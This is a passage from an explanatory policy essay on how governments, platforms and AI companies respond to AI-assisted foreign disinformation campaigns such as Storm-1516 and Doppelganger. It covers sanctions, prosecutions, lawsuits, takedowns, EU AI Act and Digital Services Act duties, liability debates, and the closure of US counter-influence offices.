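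The companies are most believable when they report something that weakens their own story. Naming a government as LKM Company's client would have made Anthropic's case more dramatic, but Anthropic said it did not know who the clients were. OpenAI likewise admitted that it could not explain the Burke Institute's representatives in Israel.

Readers can also check some of what the companies publish. Anthropic released the deployment identifier and a sample of LKM Company's sites, so a researcher who had saved copies of the pages could test whether the sites were connected. Outsiders can't use the identifier to confirm who owned the Claude account.

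## What can be done with and without a named culprit

Anthropic could ban LKM Company's Claude account without proving to outsiders who owned it. A government would need much better evidence to freeze the company's assets, and it would need to know which state, if any, had paid for the work before it could protest. The table sorts the main responses by the knowledge each one requires.

| What somebody must know | Response | Main weakness |
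|---|---|---|
| The operator or sponsor | Sanctions | The target may keep no money where they apply |
| The operator, as a particular person or firm | Prosecution | Suspects stay abroad |
| The sponsor | Diplomatic protest | It costs the sponsor little |
| The operator or sponsor | Civil suit | The victim must also prove a loss |
| A cluster of connected accounts or sites | Account bans | Operators open new accounts |
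| A cluster of connected accounts or sites | Shared indicators, such as domains and server addresses | Operators change them |
| A cluster of connected accounts or sites | Removal of domains | A new domain is cheap |
| A cluster of connected accounts or sites | Loss of advertising income | Sponsored campaigns can run at a loss |
| Nothing about the origin | Duties to mark AI content | People who mean to deceive ignore them |
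| Nothing about the origin | Platform risk assessments | Platforms assess themselves |
| Nothing about the origin | Public warnings | They may arrive after the false story |

### Sanctions on the people behind Storm-1516

On 31 December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow think tank that financed John Mark Dougan's fake news sites, and its director, Valery Korovin. The Record's *US sanctions Russian and Iranian entities for interfering in presidential election* reports allegations that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, funded the think tank and helpers in the United States. The money allegedly paid for an AI server, at least 100 websites and part of the rent on the apartment that housed the server.

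These claims are unusually specific, but Treasury did not publish the documents behind them. The files that hackers took from Dougan's devices, published almost two years later, support the claim about payments from the think tank but contain less about the GRU.

The EU listed the think tank in July 2025 and Dougan that December. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (Council of the EU, 2025) gives more cautious reasons than Treasury did. It describes Dougan as "publicly accused" of running the CopyCop websites and cites reports by Western authorities and investigators that link him to the GRU. A listing needs less proof than a criminal conviction, but EU courts can annul one that lacks a solid factual basis.

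The campaign grew after the American sanctions. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts about 300 new websites in 2025, including 35 aimed at Americans and registered on 29 January, four weeks after Treasury's announcement. The network also began publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. In October 2026, ten months after the EU sanctioned Dougan, Storm-1516 was still producing fake videos for the US midterms. NPR reports that the same Russian operations had targeted elections in France and Germany that year.

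Nobody knows how large the network would have become without sanctions, so its growth does not prove that they had no effect. But the effect might be small, because Dougan lives in Moscow and his operation runs its own AI models, which no Western AI company can cut off. Western firms that did serve the operation may not have known they were doing so. Recorded Future concluded that the 35 American-themed sites almost certainly used a server address belonging to the US company Akamai. A hosting company can refuse a sanctioned customer only if it recognises who is behind a throwaway email address.

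On 16 November 2026, the EU sanctioned another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency, and 24 of its staff (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*). The agency runs Doppelganger, a campaign that clones the websites of real newspapers, and had been under other EU sanctions since 2023. Britain had already sanctioned 22 of the employees. The new listing has similar practical effects to the old one, but the new legal regime would also let the EU ban transactions involving servers and network equipment. That could hurt a campaign more than freezing European bank accounts, which its staff may not have.

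Sanctions can also target people who do not hide their identity. The decision that listed Dougan also listed Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel. The Council of the EU accuses him of acting as a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda on television and radio and of making conspiracy theories, but it does not mention fake accounts or false identities. The case for sanctioning him is weaker because viewers could see who he was and judge him, which they could not do with an invented journalist.

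### Prosecutions and protests

Prosecutors need evidence against particular people, and usually need those people in court. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT over a $10 million operation to covertly spread pro-Russian material. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so charges like these seldom lead to a trial.

If a defendant does appear in court, prosecutors may have to share sensitive evidence with it. In 2018, US prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency and Concord Management, a company accused of funding it. Concord sent lawyers to court, which gave it a right to see some of the prosecution's evidence. The prosecutors dropped the charge against Concord in 2020, partly because they feared that it would pass sensitive information to Russia.

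A diplomatic protest is much easier, but those who make it may not expect it to work. When the EU's foreign policy chief condemned Russia's hostile activities in July 2025, she said they were highly likely to continue. A protest still puts an accusation on record, which other governments can support or question.

### The obstacles to a civil suit

Victims who want compensation have to find somebody to sue. In the United States, the bank in the invented story could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask a court to make the website's registrar identify its customer. Courts often require some evidence of a valid claim first, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. Even with a court order, the bank might get only a throwaway email address. Recorded Future found at least 43 such addresses behind CopyCop's French websites.

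Even if the bank found the operator, it would have to prove which withdrawals the article had caused. Its savers would have the same difficulty, with much smaller losses. A class action would let them share a lawyer, but American courts generally allow one for damages only when common questions outweigh individual ones, such as why each saver withdrew her money.

Foreign states have broad immunity from lawsuits. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act allows some claims for wrongs committed in the United States, but not for libel, slander, misrepresentation or deceit, which are the obvious claims for a victim of disinformation. Another exception covers commercial activity, but state propaganda will rarely fit it. Britain's State Immunity Act allows claims for death, injury and damage to tangible property, so a purely financial loss, such as a penalty on a savings account, would not qualify.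 A private contractor has much less protection than a ministry, so the most practical defendant is probably a firm with assets in the victim's own country, provided the victim can prove what it did.

Social media platforms are easy to find, but the law protects them. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. In the EU, a platform is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. The EU's Digital Services Act also lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach of the Act, but they would have to prove that the breach caused the loss.

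These obstacles remain when the harm falls on one person. In October 2026, a video probably made by Storm-1516 attributed invented claims to a former intern for Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. She said in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) that the claims were "completely made up" and harmed her reputation. She has a clearer grievance than any of the savers, but the people who made the video are probably in Russia, where an American judgment would be almost impossible to enforce.

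### How quickly operators return

An AI company or social media platform can ban accounts based on its own records, and some bans are thorough. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X and identifies 734,173 accounts as coordinated. X had suspended 96.8% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of Chinese-language accounts that did not appear coordinated. X does not publish its reasons, so some of the suspensions may have been for ordinary spam. The figures also do not show how long the accounts had been posting before they were suspended. An operator who can create thousands of accounts may simply replace the suspended ones.

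Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to open new Claude accounts, so it built detectors for the way he works and shared indicators with the platforms that carried his videos. Indicators such as account names stop being useful once he changes them, but a habit such as requesting stories in identical batches may last longer because he would have to rewrite the software to change it.

Seized websites can return within a day. The US government seized Doppelganger's domains on 4 September 2024, and DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identifies 12 replacements created within a day. These used the same names with different endings, such as .cc or .so, and the operators registered some seconds apart. In March 2026, US authorities seized four domains linked to Handala, a public persona of an Iranian state hacking unit. Handala's website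 was running again a day later, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Preparation helps operators recover quickly from takedowns. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes a campaign that keeps its content, its imitation brands and its distribution in separate layers. The articles and the accounts that promote them survive if a government seizes the domains.

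A site that returns quickly after being taken down may still lose its audience. Police have seized websites that sell attacks for knocking other sites offline. Many of these websites came back within a day or two, but most of their visitors did not. Suppose a fake newspaper with 1,000 visits a day goes offline for one day and returns at a new address with 200 visits a day. Over 30 days, it loses 1,000 visits to the outage and 23,200 because people did not follow it to the new address. A campaign that reaches readers through new social media posts would lose less, since those posts can link to the new address.

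Removing the original post also leaves copies online. X had taken down the videos about Brown and the Texas candidate James Talarico, but the Associated Press still found copies on 27 October, some with hundreds of shares. The Talarico video had appeared a week earlier, and early voting was under way.

Losing advertising harms content farms more than losing a domain, but many still have plenty of advertising. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* summarises a June 2026 investigation in which NewsGuard found advertisements for Disney, Adobe and Amazon beside fabricated stories on AI content farms. Automated systems had placed the advertisements there without the brands' knowledge. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in such findings, but anyone can check them by visiting the pages.

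Withholding advertising from sites has also become a political dispute in the United States. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission approved a merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the merged company not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views. An advertiser can still avoid fabricated news, but shared lists of sites to avoid now carry more legal risk.

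### Marking duties under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies whether or not anybody has found a campaign. Companies that provide AI systems must put machine-readable marks on generated audio, images, video and text. People and firms that use the systems professionally must label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

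These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with one exception that Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) describes as narrow. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

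The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 to explain how companies can comply with Article 50. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026), one section covers providers' marks and how to detect them, and the other covers labels on deepfakes and public-interest text. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin’ to me* (2026) points out that this is valuable because several national authorities will enforce Article 50 and may interpret it differently. The Commission added guidelines on 20 July.

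Article 50 will probably do more to inform readers about honest publishers than to expose dishonest ones. The person behind the bank story would not add a label, and could invent an editor to claim the exception for reviewed text. The Act's marking duty also covers open-source systems, but their users can switch the marks off. A mark that survives would identify only the model, not the operator or sponsor. A review of 24 randomised trials by the International Panel on the Information Environment found that labels have inconsistent effects on readers. The panel recommends explaining how AI works to people before they see misleading content.

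### Risk duties for large platforms

Besides opening data to researchers, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services create for elections, public debate and public security, among other things (Article 34). They must consider deliberate manipulation, including by fake or automated accounts. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find, for instance by changing how they recommend posts or by labelling deepfakes. Independent auditors check their work, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

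A platform can meet these duties without knowing who runs a campaign. If 40 accounts push the bank story into thousands of feeds, the platform has to ask why its recommendation system helped them. But the platform writes the assessment itself and chooses much of the evidence. The Act also concerns systemic risks, and a rumour in one savers' group may be too small to count, even if it could harm the bank.

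The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over election risks in December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential vote. It issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, fining X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These failings make manipulation easier to hide, but the Commission did not find in that decision that X had mishandled an influence campaign.

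In August 2026 the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, which extends the same duties to an AI company. A newly designated service has four months to comply, so OpenAI's first risk assessment for ChatGPT is due around the end of 2026. The assessment should cover planted propaganda that the chatbot repeats, since that is a risk of the search service itself.

### Should AI developers and platforms pay?

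Some people want the law to go further and hold AI developers or platforms responsible for campaigns that use their services. One argument is that fines on the contractors who run the campaigns are unlikely to deter them. Suppose a contractor earns €50,000 from a campaign and the authorities catch and fine one such contractor in a hundred. The fine would have to exceed €5 million to make the work unprofitable on average, and a small contractor could not pay it. AI developers and platforms are easy to find and have enough assets that the threat of a large fine could deter them.

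Another argument comes from the economics of accidents, where the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in 1970 that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them at the lowest cost. A saver cannot investigate every rumour about her bank, but a platform can compare the behaviour of thousands of accounts, and an AI developer can notice a customer who requests hundreds of false news stories. Schroeder and colleagues attribute the harm from AI swarms to design, commercial incentives and governance, and prefer practical mechanisms to voluntary compliance.

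Calabresi's test can justify screening by a platform or count against it, depending on how much harm wrongful removals do. Suppose a platform could spend $2 million a year on screening that stops 20 campaigns, each of which would have caused $300,000 of damage. The screening would prevent $6 million of damage, for a net gain of $4 million. If it also removed 50,000 innocent posts, it would be worthwhile only if the average wrongful removal did less than $80 of harm. Removing a holiday photograph may do less harm than that, but removing an exile's report on police violence probably does more.

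Critics expect liability to cause over-removal because most of the harm from removing a true post falls on people other than the platform. A company that pays damages for every false post it leaves up, and nothing for a true one it takes down, will delete whatever looks doubtful. Much of this work is already automated. EU DisinfoLab cites TikTok's statement that automated systems took down 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. That figure does not show how often the systems were wrong.

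Free expression is a separate objection, because it would apply even to a platform that made no mistakes. Many false statements are legal, and people disagree about which statements are false. American courts are especially wary of laws that restrict false speech. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law that would have made large platforms block some election deepfakes, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230. He also struck down a related law on free-speech grounds.

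Open-weight models are the main obstacle to holding AI developers liable. Meta cannot see what Dougan does with the Llama models on his server, and no law could recall the copies already downloaded. Strict liability might stop companies in some countries from releasing such models. That would hurt the researchers and small firms who use them honestly, while propagandists could carry on with old models or new ones from elsewhere. Supporters of liability can reply that many operators still choose Claude or ChatGPT, so a duty to monitor those services would catch some of them. But that duty would also encourage the more careful operators to leave those services, and investigators would then lose the kind of records that exposed Dark Clark.

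The case for platform duties is stronger than the case for developer liability, because even an operator with a private model has to publish somewhere. The case is strongest for duties that concern behaviour. A platform can look for accounts that are secretly run by the same operator without deciding whether their claims are true, but coordination detectors make errors, so it should also give people a way to appeal. Such duties would do little about a persona in a private chat group or a website that gets its visitors from search engines.

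### The public bodies that used to expose campaigns

Since 2025, the US government has closed or cut back most of the offices that exposed foreign influence campaigns.

| Body | What it did | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracked and exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Congress let its mandate lapse in December 2024. Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 | Rubio said that it had silenced and censored Americans |
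| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert campaigns and warned platforms about them | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources for more pressing work and prevent political abuse |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped to identify fake election videos in public | In February 2025 it put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave | Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had said that the agency was far off its mission |
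| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Brought together intelligence on foreign campaigns | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut it and move its core work elsewhere | She called it redundant and said that the previous administration had used it to suppress free speech |

The complaint about censorship has some basis. The Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, which rated American news sites and advised advertisers on which to avoid. Conservative publishers with low ratings therefore had reason to object. In 2024, the Supreme Court considered claims that federal officials had pressured platforms into deleting Americans' posts. It ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken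 the law. Instead of closing whole offices, the government could have taken the much narrower step of banning contact with platforms about Americans' posts, and continued to expose foreign operations.

The effect was visible at the next national election, in 2026. In October 2024, when a video appeared to show somebody tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly attributed it to Russian operators the day after it spread. In October 2026, researchers at Clemson University, Graphika and Alethea did most of the public work on the fake videos of Senate candidates, and CISA did not answer the Associated Press's request for comment. Two senior Democrats in Congress described a classified report on foreign meddling, which shows that American intelligence agencies were still monitoring it, but voters could not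 read the report.

Private researchers identified the Talarico video quickly, so the loss of an official statement may have made little difference in that case. But their work depends on funding or customers. An official statement can also reach people who have never heard of Graphika, though it will persuade only those who trust the government issuing it.

European governments have been moving in the other direction. France has VIGINUM and Sweden has its Psychological Defence Agency, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to link national efforts. These bodies may notice a campaign that targets several countries, but they have no duty to protect American voters.

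### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory that would take on some of this work without belonging to any one government. In an early draft of their paper, from May 2025, they called for the United Nations to back it. In the version published in *Science*, they describe a looser network of academic groups and non-governmental organisations. Its members would agree on common standards of evidence, share findings and help others respond faster.

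Common standards could reduce the confusion caused by different confidence scales and repeated attributions. An observatory could require each member to say which evidence it had seen for itself. The observatory could also publish the errors its detectors make, something companies have little reason to do.

The proposed observatory would probably be most useful for finding clusters and least useful for naming sponsors, since academics and charities do not have intercepted orders or payment records. Critics of the Global Engagement Center would have similar concerns about any network that labels accounts as inauthentic, even if it took no government money. The observatory would also need posting records from the platforms, but the researchers left platform executives out of the proposed network because they distrust the executives' commercial incentives. Its members could apply for those records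 under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, but only to study risks within the EU.
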